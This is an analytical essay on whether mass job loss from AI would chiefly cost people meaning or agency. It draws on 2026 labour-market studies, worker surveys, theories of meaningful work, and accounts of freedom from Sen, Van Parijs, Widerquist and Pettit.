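# Meaning or agency: what people would lose if AI caused widespread job loss

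## Two answers to what job loss would take from people

Most adults below retirement age live on income from paid work, either their own or that of someone in their household. Work also gives the people who do it a timetable, colleagues, social standing and some bargaining power with an employer who needs them. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over most of this work, governments or the owners of the machines could in principle keep paying people. Writers on the subject give two main answers to what people would still lose. Some say they would lose meaning, which includes purpose, achievement and a recognised place among others. Others say they would lose agency, which is a person's power to set aims, choose among real options and act on the choice.

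The two answers call for different remedies. People who lack purpose need something worth doing, while people who live on someone else's goodwill need a claim to support that nobody can withdraw. Interesting activities can't give them that claim.

### Employment in late 2026 and the forecasts

In the United States, where most of the newest figures come from, AI had not caused mass unemployment by the autumn of 2026. The unemployment rate fell to 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The damage so far, if AI is the cause, falls on people trying to get hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement.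 But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age, mostly because employers had stopped hiring them rather than because they had dismissed them. The economists call this finding descriptive, not causal, because the gap narrows when they control for education and part of the divergence began before generative AI.

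Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 was no higher than in earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Employment in exposed occupations can still fall without raising unemployment, because a graduate whom no software firm will hire may take a job in a shop. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also describe slow hiring, and report that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implied. The researchers who produced that figure add that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

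*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports no decline in industry payrolls linked to AI exposure through the first quarter of 2026, but notes that such data would look the same in the early phase of a large effect as with no effect at all. A real effect should appear first within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers, which is where the 19% gap is.

The case for expecting larger losses depends on how fast AI automates work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, models an economy in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations. That search takes time, so faster automation leaves more people between jobs. In the middle scenario, US unemployment reaches 4.6% by 2030. In the extreme one, it reaches nearly 12%, and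 almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the same model, the extreme path would probably require AI systems that improve themselves and firms that adopt them quickly. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this path was better read as a thought experiment. But the model leaves out highly capable robots and recessions, so unemployment could go higher than 12%. Even at 12%, most people who want a job would have one, so none of these scenarios includes the end of most paid work.

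### Income, meaning and agency

Losing a job can take three different things from a person: income, meaning and agency. Meaning in life is what makes a life worthwhile, as distinct from pleasant. Philosophers disagree about whether the life must actually be worthwhile or only seem so. Agency is the ability to make decisions, both alone, such as where to live or which job offer to turn down, and with others, such as how to run their society.

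The meaning view is that, income aside, the main thing people lose with paid work is meaning. The agency view is that it is control over their own lives, whether individual or collective.

The two answers differ on which loss is larger, so people who hold one can accept that the other loss is real. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) is about what should count as value once machines can do most cognitive work. It lists agency and meaning as separate things that an economy can weaken while its output grows. Ruan also lists what work provides besides pay, including identity, status, contribution, bargaining power and skill formation. The first three seem to fit the meaning view, and bargaining power clearly fits the agency view. Skill formation could fit either, since people can both take pride in a skill and sell it.

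Someone can prefer jobs to cash without holding the meaning view. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on payments to people who have lost their jobs. His reason, as Irwin and Brown quote it, is that "tighter job markets give workers options". A worker with several offers can ask for better pay and conditions. This argument is about control, so it would hold even if all those jobs were dull.

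Public argument easily confuses meaning with agency. A 2026 opinion column in Utah's Deseret News begins by naming human agency as what AI most endangers. A few paragraphs later its author, the founder of the General AI Proficiency Institute, writes that the greatest risk is "the loss of meaning", and in the next sentence that it is the loss of "our greatest asset, our human agency". The column defines agency both as a choice "to act rather than be acted upon", which concerns control, and as an ability to contribute something of value, which is much closer to meaning. Perhaps the author thinks that one loss leads to the other. That is a respectable position, but it needs an argument, and using the words interchangeably does not provide one. The confusion also affects the advice. The column recommends family life, service to others and lifelong learning, which would suit a person who lacks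 purpose. It also warns against dependency, but does not discuss who would control the support that people came to depend on.

Most Americans seem to think job loss would take away people's purpose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. This isn't evidence against the agency view, because respondents could not choose control instead of purpose and dignity.

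### Why assume that the income is replaced

Ordinary unemployment makes the two views hard to compare because people lose their income along with whatever else work gave them. A man who loses his wage may stop seeing friends because he cannot pay for an evening out, accept a bad job because the rent is due, and feel useless on both counts. Lack of money might explain all of this. If someone replaced his income in full, money could no longer explain what he still lacked, and the two views disagree about what that would be. Chan and colleagues, four researchers at Google DeepMind who reviewed the evidence on people without jobs, report that unemployment harms well-being by more than the fall in income accounts for, which suggests that he would still lack something.

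Full replacement of lost wages is an assumption, not a forecast. Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that, in the extreme scenario, US output reaches $44.4 trillion by 2030, against about $33.6 trillion without AI, while workers together earn roughly what they would have earned anyway. Close to $11 trillion a year of extra output therefore goes to the owners of capital. That would be enough to make up lost wages, but whether the money reached the people who had lost them would depend on political decisions that the model leaves out.

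Much of the dispute depends on what the assumption that lost income would be replaced leaves out. It settles how much people receive, but not who pays, on what conditions, or who could later change or stop the payments. A defender of the agency view can therefore say that two people with the same income differ in what matters, which is how much that income depends on other people's decisions. A defender of the meaning view can answer that even a perfectly safe income leaves a person with nothing that anybody needs from her.

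### Three measures of well-being

Researchers who study people without jobs usually ask them how they are doing, and the answers depend on which aspect of well-being the researchers ask about. Chan and colleagues describe the common measures. Mood, which psychologists call affective well-being, is the presence of feelings such as joy and contentment and the relative absence of sadness, anger and stress. Life satisfaction, or evaluative well-being, is a person's judgement of her life as a whole, which researchers measure by asking how far she agrees with a statement such as "I am satisfied with my life". Sense of purpose falls under eudaimonic well-being, the extent to which people realise their potential.

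People who lose their jobs often report much the same day-to-day mood as before, but lower life satisfaction. A researcher who measured only mood might conclude that losing a job does little harm.

None of the three measures gives a clean test between the meaning view and the agency view. Eudaimonic questionnaires seem best suited to the meaning view, but they typically score autonomy along with purpose in life, personal growth and self-acceptance. A fall in the combined score could therefore reflect a loss of purpose or a loss of control, and researchers would need the separate scores to know which. All such measures can also miss a lack of agency. If an official could stop a woman's income at any moment but never does, she may still be cheerful, satisfied and full of purpose. On the agency view she still lacks something, though a defender of the meaning view may well doubt that a loss nobody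 feels can be the main one.

### The translator

Consider a translator aged 45 who loses her job to AI and keeps her full pay for life. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) reports that translator employment fell in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more, and that better machine translation has reduced demand for foreign-language skills in general. So the skill she spent twenty years on no longer earns much anywhere, and at 45 she is too young for her neighbours to assume she has retired. Her income is the same in each of four versions of her story.

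(a) The translator chose to leave. When her firm switched to machine translation, it offered her a choice between checking the output and taking full pay for life, and she took the pay. Her readers are gone, and so is the satisfaction of getting a difficult sentence right, just as they would be if the firm had fired her, though her life may still lack nothing. If she does not miss them, is that because the decision was hers, or because people who decide to leave tend to have something else to go to?

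(b) Her employer dismissed her, and she lives on a state payment that parliament can cut each year, though it never has. She has as much money and free time as the woman who chose to leave. But her situation differs in two ways that are easy to confuse. She had no say in leaving, and her income isn't secure. Would making the payment permanent be enough, or would the dismissal still hurt? And if what hurts is the thought that nobody needs her, would either a permanent payment or a say in leaving help?

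(c) Her employer gives her a post translating texts nobody reads. She has regular hours, colleagues, a job title and a payslip, so to an outsider she seems to have lost nothing. She may translate beautifully. Is her work worth less because nobody reads it, and would it be worth less if she never found out? Her post also depends on someone else's decision to keep it. It may matter to her whether she could leave and keep the money.

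(d) She owns assets that pay the same sum. The job is gone, but parliament has no yearly vote on her income, and she can turn down any offer or sell some assets to start something of her own. If control was what the dismissed translator lacked, ownership gives much of it back. It does not bring back her readers or give her any say in how her country uses the machines that replaced her. If most of her fellow citizens were in the same position, it is not obvious that private security would make up for having no say.

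## Meaning: what it is and how losing a job could destroy it

The translator loses her readers in every version of her story, and on the meaning view this is her most important loss. Whether that is right depends partly on what meaning is. People use the word for contentment, for a good job and for the worth of a whole life, and someone can lose one of these while keeping the others.

### Happiness, meaning and meaningful work

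Happiness is how good a life feels to the person living it, but a meaningful life can feel bad for long stretches. A woman who nurses her dying father may be tired and miserable for a year, yet count that year among the most worthwhile of her life. Someone on a permanent cruise may enjoy every day and still suspect that none of it matters.

Happiness and meaning also vary differently with national income. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, asks what would happen to well-being if AI could outperform people at intellectual work in general. Life satisfaction rises steadily with national income, although each extra dollar adds less than the one before. But when the polling firm Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor countries said yes more often than people in rich ones. The psychologists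 Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, whose analysis Stevenson cites, found that this gap disappears once they account for how religious people are, so poverty itself probably doesn't give people a sense of purpose.

The pattern is milder within Japan, where the government asks people how much *ikigai* they feel. Ikigai is an everyday word for what makes life worth living. Richer people report more of it, but income is much more weakly linked to ikigai than to life satisfaction. People who volunteer and take part in community life also report more ikigai, perhaps because volunteering gives them a purpose or because people with a purpose are more likely to volunteer.

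Meaningful work helps make the worker's life worthwhile. It is easy to confuse with the other good things people get at work. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four goods of work besides money: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. The psychologist Marie Jahoda made a comparable list, which she called the latent benefits of a job. According to Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal objects that such theories mix up meaningful work with whatever people happen to gain at work. A night guard may like his colleagues and enjoy his neighbours' respect while thinking that the building needs no guard. If AI took his job, he would need new company but not a new purpose, because guarding never gave him one.

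### Three theories of meaning

On a subjective theory, a life has meaning when the person living it cares enough about what she does with it. Sisyphus is an awkward case for this theory. In Greek myth, the gods condemned him to roll a boulder up a hill forever and watch it roll down each time. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods also gave him a strong desire to roll boulders. Sisyphus would then get what he wanted every day, and a subjective theorist would have to say that his life has as much meaning as that of a doctor who loves her work.

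The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, comes close to accepting this. She compares Sisyphus with Hirayama, who cleans public toilets with great care in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, and argues that his attitude makes his life meaningful and that the particular job is unimportant. But the attitude she praises includes a sense of service to others, and Hirayama's work does benefit the people who use the toilets, while Sisyphus's work benefits nobody.

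On an objective theory, a life has meaning when it brings about something of real value, whatever the person thinks of it. For example, a laboratory technician's careful checks might keep a vaccine safe for millions of people, even though she drifted into the job, finds it dull and never thinks about the patients. An objective theorist would say her life is very meaningful, even if she doesn't see it that way.

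The philosopher Susan Wolf combines the two. She writes that "meaning in life arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and adds that the person must be able to do something about the thing she loves. Wolf can therefore deny that either the happy Sisyphus or the bored technician has found meaning. But it is hard to decide what counts as objectively attractive. Suppose a man has given thirty years to competitive crosswords, loves them and solves them brilliantly. On Wolf's theory, those years were meaningful only if crosswords deserve them, and her readers will disagree about whether they do. If machines did most of the useful work, many more people might fill their days with games, and anyone who holds a mixed theory would have to judge whether those games were worthwhile enough to give their lives meaning.

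The translator's loss depends on which theory of meaning is right. If meaning lies in caring, a new passion would restore it. If it lies in valuable results, she may have lost a good deal without noticing, though she could make up for it by doing good in another way. On Wolf's theory, she needs to find something worth doing that she also loves, which is harder than finding either alone.

### The argument for the meaning view

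As an argument, the meaning view starts from three claims:

1. Paid work is a major source of meaning for many people.
2. AI would remove that source.
3. These people could not replace it well enough.

If all three are true, these people would suffer a serious loss. Money would probably not make up for it, since income on its own seems to do little for people's sense of purpose. But a defender of the meaning view would still need to compare this loss with the loss of control that comes with it, which might be greater.

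### How much meaning people get from their jobs

*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 70% of American workers surveyed considered paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. The share was 64% for their personal identity and 81% for their role in their family, perhaps because their wages support the family.

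The researchers also asked all adults about the future, and 65% agreed that if AI made work less meaningful, people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity, while 52% agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. These figures don't show that Americans fear a loss of meaning more than a loss of control, because the researchers asked people to suppose that work had already become less meaningful in the question about purpose, but included no such supposition in the question about control.

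People may readily give up something very important to them if the price is right. In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs of Oxford and Google DeepMind tried to find that price by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Workers rated the importance of nine features of their working lives, including salary, a sense of purpose and the chance to meet people. Jacobs used eight of these ratings to sort the workers into four profiles, according to the kind of feature they rated highest.

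| Profile | What these workers value most | Share of classified workers | Would refuse 120% of pay to quit | Most common plan if they lost the job and had a basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 23% | Volunteering or caring for others (57%) |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | Leisure, rest or travel (79%) |
| Community | Belonging and company at work | 23% | 17% | Volunteering or caring for others (51%) |
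| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 17% | Another job or their own business (55%) |

The profiles were about equally common among people with low, middle and high incomes, so finding purpose at work is not limited to the well paid. But the share of workers in each profile depends on how Jacobs broke ties. About 2,000 of the 6,224 workers he classified gave their top score to more than one kind of feature, and he placed each of them in the profile whose top score was rarer. A worker who gave pay and purpose the same high score would normally count as intrinsic. His results hold up when he drops the tie-breaking rule, but the table does not show that three-quarters of workers are driven by something other than money.

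To find out what would persuade people to leave, Jacobs offered each worker an imaginary guaranteed income, starting at 60% of her salary and rising in steps of ten points to 120%. His reasoning comes down to one equation:

T* = M + (N_job − N_out) / α

T* is the smallest payment for which she would quit, M is her salary, and α is the value she puts on extra money. N_job is the purpose, companionship and status she gets from the job, and N_out is what she would have of these without it. She would need more than her salary to quit if the job gives her more of these things than she would have without it, and would accept less than her salary if it gives her less.

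A slight majority of workers had agreed to leave by the time the offer reached 80% of salary, about 65% by 90% and about 75% by 100%. If we take them at their word, most workers expect the benefits of leaving, at least in free time, to make up for a pay cut. The 20% who refused even 120% are the best evidence for the meaning view. Intrinsic workers refused more often than transactional ones. In Jacobs's main estimates they also wanted between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points more of their salary, or about $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a US salary of $60,000. That is a small amount if their jobs give their lives purpose, although his estimate rises to 10 points if he assumes that the people who refused would have wanted double their pay.

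Refusing an offer also doesn't necessarily show that a worker finds meaning in the job. One in seven transactional workers, who say they work mainly for the money, refused 120%. Some may have expected promotions, although Jacobs finds that young workers, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, accepted the lowest offers. Others may have doubted that anyone would keep paying them for life, a reason that fits the agency view.

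The survey's offers were hypothetical, and people may be poor judges of how they would feel a year after quitting. The offers also concerned only the worker's present job. Her friends would still have jobs, and she could take the income and work elsewhere, as most status-driven workers said they would. After widespread automation, there might be nowhere else to work. In India, where the online sample was mostly graduates, 29% refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. Jacobs adds that people in rewarding jobs may learn to value purpose while people in dull ones learn to value pay, so his profiles may describe jobs as much as people.

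Perhaps a fifth to a third of workers seem to get meaning from their jobs that they would be reluctant to give up for money. Many others value what their work gives them but would trade it for a secure income and more free time.

### How AI could take the meaning out of work

AI could most obviously remove this source of meaning by removing the job, but that has not happened on a large scale. The philosopher John Danaher describes a less obvious way in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he lists the "severance problem" among five threats that automation poses to human flourishing. In Marinescu's summary, AI cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, and so weakens their sense of achievement.

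Of Danaher's other threats, only the threat that AI will restrict or manipulate people's choices is clearly about agency in the sense that the agency view requires. His "agency problem" is that people lose the chance to contribute to others and to exercise their virtues, which is closer to a loss of meaning than to a loss of control. He also fears that AI will capture people's attention for profit and make the world harder to understand.

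Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, use the term "achievement gap" for the effect of severance inside a workplace. For Danaher, an achievement requires a valuable result, real effort and a voluntary decision to pursue it. If the translator had accepted her firm's offer to check the machine's output, readers would still have received good translations. But the machine would have done the difficult part, so she could have taken little credit for the sentences she approved, and she would have lost much of what she liked about her job even though she kept it.

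In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) goes further and argues that a machine can make a job less meaningful even if nobody ever uses the machine. In his model, workers value producing something useful and making a difference by doing it themselves. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post that works through the model, explains that this difference depends on a "perceived fallback", meaning what the worker believes would have happened without her. Suppose that a radiologist's report is worth 10 to a patient and that without her the hospital would have managed something worth 4. Her contribution is 6. Then a company demonstrates a machine whose reports are worth 9. Her report is still worth 10 to the patient, but her contribution has fallen to 1.

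This loss has economic effects in the model. If wages can adjust, the hospital must pay more to fill a job that has become less rewarding, and a machine that was not worth buying before may become the cheaper option. If her contract fixes her wage, the radiologist bears the loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans calls this a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A company that sells the machine can gain from demonstrating it in public, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less attractive. According to SmarterArticles, Gans also notes that fully compensating workers through wages changes who bears the loss but does not restore the lost meaning.

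Gans counts meaning as workers experience it, even when it rests on a false belief that an honest demonstration would correct. On a subjective theory of meaning, the radiologist is harmed when she learns about the machine, whereas on an objective theory her contribution had already shrunk when the machine became available, and the demonstration only made her aware of it.

Gans's central assumption is open to doubt, because most workers have always known that somebody else could do their job. A nurse does not usually conclude that her shift was pointless just because a colleague would have covered it. She may care much more about having looked after the patient than about what would have happened otherwise. If most people are like her, the effect Gans describes could be small.

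*When AI Does the Work* (Milena Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which crediting identical creative work to AI instead of a human affected how much meaning people found in a task and how much effort they would put into it. Evidence from workplaces suggests a modest effect. An earlier study of twenty European countries by Nikolova and other colleagues, as described by SmarterArticles, found that an average rise of 389% in the use of robots between 2005 and 2020 corresponded to a 3.5% fall in how meaningful workers found their jobs. Autonomy at work fell too, so this evidence also gives some support to the agency view. But the study covered industrial robots, which did little of the work that translators and radiologists do.

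If Danaher and Gans are right, keeping people in jobs would not be enough to keep their work meaningful, so guaranteed jobs alone would not solve the problem the meaning view describes.

### Whether people could find meaning elsewhere

Many people already find meaning outside work. The physicist Max Tegmark lists sports, hobbies, learning, families, friends, clubs, religious organisations and political movements as sources of it. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, observes that smoking and obesity also create jobs but nobody recommends them for that reason, so people must value some things above employment. Danaher points out that volunteers and hobbyists achieve excellence, serve others and win respect, and he thinks more people would do so if they did not have to spend their days earning a living. Scripter calls this the "other sources" objection to the meaning view.

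Danaher also defends a stronger version, which Scripter calls the "better sources" objection. Danaher thinks paid work is structurally bad because it subjects people to hierarchies and leaves them little autonomy. On this argument, people's lives could become more meaningful if they lost their jobs, because they would have time for better things.

Danaher's own severance problem limits this argument. He worries that AI may eventually separate people from all kinds of moral and intellectual activity, paid or unpaid. An amateur historian who spends her retirement reconstructing her village's history may find that an AI system can do it in an afternoon. Friendship, sport and prayer look safer, because taking part is what matters in them.

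The economist Daniel Susskind gives a reason to expect that people would adapt. His *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) examines the common belief that work and meaning go together, and concludes, as quoted by Scripter, that the relationship is "highly contingent" and varies with the person, the job, the place and the period. People may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which at present is work.

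Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* offers some historical support with the example of eighteenth-century aristocrats, who did not work for pay or look to work for meaning. The example is weaker than it seems, because aristocrats had land, rank and influence at court, and some of them governed. They show that people can live without wages when they have power and a secure income, and a defender of the agency view would say that these advantages were why they managed so well.

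The economist Tyler Cowen has forecast that people will have too much meaning in their lives rather than too little. Meaning is different from happiness, and people who live through a war or raise a very sick child often have more purpose than they would wish for. If AI brings changes on that scale, some people may have urgent things to do whether or not they have jobs. But this would help the translator only if she were needed for some of them.

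#### What happened to housewives

Twentieth-century housewives may be a closer precedent than the aristocrats. Stevenson describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the need for skilled work at home. At first people raised their standards, keeping cleaner houses and cooking more elaborate meals, and in 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. As the work became less necessary, many of them felt what Stevenson calls a "meaning gap", which Betty Friedan had described in 1963 as "the problem that has no name". Friedan urged women to build new identities through education, civic life, creative pursuits and, for many, paid work, rather than return to the old drudgery.

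Both sides can use this case. Women had found dignity in unpaid work and in their ties to family, neighbours and congregations, so a wage was never the only route to purpose. When new technology weakened one of their sources of meaning, they eventually found others. But many of them found it in paid work, which AI might make unavailable. Women's participation in the US labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Some feminists distrusted paid work as the alternative, and Germaine Greer joked that she had not fought to get women out from behind vacuum cleaners in order to put them on the board of Hoover.

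Stevenson proposes that societies should honour roles such as carer, neighbour, mentor and coach. Marinescu sees a practical obstacle, because wages push people to work even when they do not feel like it, but nothing similar pushes them towards the activities that would make their lives worth living.

#### Scripter's reply

Scripter accepts that people could live meaningfully in a world without work, but he denies that this helps the workers AI displaces in the meantime, for reasons that concern both their society and the workers themselves.

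In societies like today's, a job gives people more than something to do. Scripter cites the business-school professors Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who argue that employers provide the platforms from which most people can make a real contribution to society. A software engineer can improve a product that millions of people use, and few of her hobbies will reach as many. Scripter also cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who argues that people who lose their jobs permanently come to see themselves as freeloaders. The argument about platforms is partly about influence, so it supports the agency view as much as the meaning view.

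Scripter's more original point is that a source of meaning can exist but be unavailable to a particular person because of her history. He calls this the accessibility problem. He draws on theories that locate meaning in a person's long-term projects, commitments and sense of who she is. The philosopher Bernard Williams called the most important of these "ground projects", the undertakings that give someone a reason to go on living. People build them up over years and cannot replace them at will. A designer who loses her career to AI may know that music makes other people's lives worthwhile and still have no training in it or interest in learning it.

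He names two ways AI could cause such losses. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life. A "meaning wipe" is the disappearance of a whole kind of source, such as an occupation. If self-driving lorries replaced long-distance drivers within a few years, drivers who had made life on the road part of their identity would suffer both. They would have little time to adapt and, with the whole occupation gone, could not do the same job for another employer.

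This is a good answer to anyone who thinks hobbies make job loss harmless. But the meaning view also requires that displaced workers be unable to replace what they lost, and the argument does not establish that. Scripter accepts that people can form new identities, though he says the change may be slow, difficult and in some cases never complete. How slow it is and how often it fails are questions of fact, and his evidence is mainly individual examples and other writers' descriptions. His argument also applies only to people who have built their lives around their work. Jacobs's transactional workers, most of whom would happily rest or travel, have much less to lose.

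Job loss could also be easier to bear when it affects more people. Much of the harm Rosa describes comes from shame, which depends on what everyone else is doing. A driver may feel like a failure if he is the only unemployed man in his street, but less so if half the street is out of work, because he has company and more reason not to blame himself. Scripter's case is therefore strongest for a society in which many people have lost their jobs but most have not. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's model, with unemployment at nearly 12%, roughly fits that description.

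#### Grief and adapted preferences

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in a 2025 essay that Scripter quotes, thinks that a future without work could be much better overall than the present, but that people who had built their lives around work could still reasonably grieve for it. Later generations who had never worked might have nothing to grieve for. Lederman also stresses that earlier generations adjusted to the washing machine, the dishwasher and the air conditioner one at a time over a lifetime, and that it would be very different "in five years, to experience the progress of a century". On this view, the case for slowing automation is much stronger than the case for preserving jobs forever.

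Michael Cholbi, also a philosopher, is more suspicious of the wish to work. He argues that it is an adaptive preference, one that people form because their circumstances offer them little else. If people want jobs because they grew up in societies that tie income, respect and company to having one, then the strength of their wish is little evidence that jobs are good for them. A housewife in 1950 might have sincerely wanted nothing more than a spotless house, but few people now would think this justified keeping her at home.

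The argument weakens any attempt to prove the value of work from surveys, including the finding that 70% of American workers say their jobs matter to their sense of purpose. But circumstances shape nearly everything people want, including their love of their own language or home town, so Cholbi has to show that the circumstances behind the wish to work are bad, and that people with better options would have less desire to work. Jacobs's respondents give him some support, since most of them would leave their present jobs for a guaranteed income below their salary.

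How people came to want something also makes little difference to how much it hurts to lose it. A fifty-year-old driver who learned to love driving because he had few other choices still loves it. Cholbi accepts this, and according to Scripter he recommends that policymakers consider what displaced workers lose during the move to a society with less work. His argument is therefore a reason not to raise the next generation to depend on jobs for their purpose, but it does little to weaken the claims of people who already do.

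## Agency: what it takes to control one's own life without a wage

A lorry driver who loses his job to AI might find something new to live for, perhaps coaching a football team. He would still need an income, and whoever provided it might gain the power to tell him how to live. On the agency view, he should worry most about this dependence, however much he enjoys coaching.

In the agency view, agency means control over one's own life. This differs from the moral agency that Danaher fears people will lose, since a rich recluse may have full control of his life and do nobody any good. It also differs from feeling in control. A man may feel that he runs his own life because he doesn't know that the uncle who supports him is about to stop, while a woman with a secure pension may lie awake worrying about it. The feeling probably matters a good deal to their happiness, but they can't tell from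 it who could cut off their income.

### Three kinds of control

A worker who loses her job can lose three kinds of control. Choice of exit means that she decides whether to leave. The power to refuse means that she can turn down an offer, or leave an arrangement, without losing her livelihood. Freedom from domination means that nobody has the power to interfere in her life at will, whether or not they would use it. Workers often lose all three at once, but a worker could lose any one of them and keep the others on the same income.

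If she lives on her own assets after her firm has dismissed her against her wishes, she has lost only her choice of exit.

Now suppose she resigns to take a lifelong public pension that requires her to help in a library for twenty hours a week. The law fixes her duties, and a court would stop any official who tried to add to them. She chose to leave her job, and nobody has arbitrary power over her, but she has lost the power to refuse, because she would have nothing to live on if she stopped helping in the library.

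Finally, suppose that she resigns and lives on two sources of income. A small annuity of her own covers food and rent, so she can say no to anyone without going hungry. The rest comes from a private foundation whose director can stop it without giving a reason. She would survive if he did, but she would have to give up much of the life she has built. She has the power to refuse, but the director still dominates her, and she has reason to avoid offending him when he asks for her opinion.

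### Four accounts of freedom

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of looking at a person, as someone whose life can go well or badly and as someone with aims of her own. He argued that neither view can replace the other. Some of her aims may do nothing for her well-being or even damage it, as a hunger striker's do.

Sen also separated what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve, and Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the grid he forms by combining this distinction with the one between agency and well-being. The grid helps to explain what people could lose even on full pay. The translator might be well, and free to live comfortably, but if her aim was to bring Hungarian novelists to English readers and no publisher will now look at a human translation, she has lost much of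 her freedom to pursue it. Ananta Kumar Giri, of the Madras Institute of Development Studies, objects that dividing agency from well-being in this way is unhelpful and that Sen neglects how people develop themselves. The two probably rise and fall together in most lives, but the agency view requires only that one can sometimes change without the other.

In The Brussels Times' *Yes, freedom! But true freedom, freedom for all*, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs distinguishes formal freedom, the right to do things, from real freedom, the power to do them, which requires resources. A beggar has the right to fly to Lisbon but cannot afford the ticket. Gough (1996), in *Justifying Basic Income?*, sets out Van Parijs's three conditions for a free society: it has a well-enforced system of rights, each person owns herself, and each has the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she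 might want. Since one person's opportunities can limit another's, Van Parijs (2021) wants institutions to give those with the least real freedom as much of it as is sustainable.

The word "might" matters, because without it a government could make people freer by persuading them to want less. It also leads to a disagreement with Sen. Suppose the translator could have either an extra £5,000 a year or a law that keeps Hungarian in schools, for which she has campaigned all her life. The money would give her more real freedom, because she could do more of the things she might want to do. On Sen's account, the law could do more for her as an agent, because it advances an aim she actually has.

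Real freedom is also hard to measure. According to a review from the Citizen's Income Trust, the political philosopher Brian Barry objected that we can say one set of options gives more freedom than another only if it contains everything in the other and more. Replacing a wage rarely meets that condition. A translator who gets full pay for life can spend her days as she likes, but she can no longer earn a living by translating. Neither her old set of options nor her new one contains the other, so we can't determine whether she is freer from the definition of real freedom alone.

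In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), Karl Widerquist distinguishes freedom that comes in degrees from the status of being a free person, which slaves and prisoners lack. A prisoner given an endless supply of videos has more options than before but is still a prisoner.

Widerquist bases his definition of a free person on self-ownership, the idea that each person has the same rights over her body and abilities that an owner has over property. He narrows this to the right to control what she does, so an income tax does not make her unfree. He adds that her control must be effective, meaning she needs an acceptable alternative to working for other people. He borrows his test of acceptability from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who counted an alternative as unacceptable only if it was both worse than what the person chose and bad in absolute terms. By this test, a cleaner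 who would otherwise sleep on the street is forced to clean, but a banker who could have been a teacher is not forced into banking.

Widerquist defines freedom as the power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people, or the "power to say no" for short. "Active" excludes rules that only keep people out of each other's way, so an order to stay off a building site does not make anyone unfree, but an order to pick up a hammer and help does. "Willing" means that a translator has no complaint against a firm that no longer wants her, provided she can live without finding another firm. The definition therefore covers the power to refuse but not the choice of exit.

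Widerquist and Van Parijs both favour a basic income, but they disagree about what a country should do if it cannot afford one that covers people's needs. Van Parijs would pay everyone the highest sustainable amount every year, even if nobody could live on it. Widerquist would pay enough to live on for as many years of each person's life as possible, even if young adults had to do some years of service before they qualified.

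In *Property and the Power to Say No*, Widerquist (2006) compares a woman confined to bed by illness with a woman kept in her house by guards. He considers only the second woman unfree, even if she can do more than the first, because he thinks freedom concerns relations between people. Under Sen's approach, illness also takes away freedom, because what counts is what each woman is actually able to do.

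Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, developed an older republican idea that he named "freedom as non-domination" in 1997. On his account, a person or group dominates someone if it can interfere arbitrarily in her choices. Some philosophers call power arbitrary when nothing forces its holders to consider the interests of those under it. Samuel Arnold uses this definition in *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, where he compares a slave owner with a university library. The library has power over its readers, because it can fine them and refuse to lend them books. But it has to follow public rules that serve the readers, and they can complain if it breaks them, so they do not need to flatter the librarian.

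If a woman's brother legally controls her money but always gives her whatever she asks for, she has the same capabilities, in Sen's sense, as a woman with her own bank account, but on Pettit's account her brother still dominates her. Pettit's account also differs from Van Parijs's. If two women have secure incomes and can live decently, but only one can afford a year abroad, she has more of what Van Parijs calls real freedom. Neither woman is dominated, though, because nobody has power over them.

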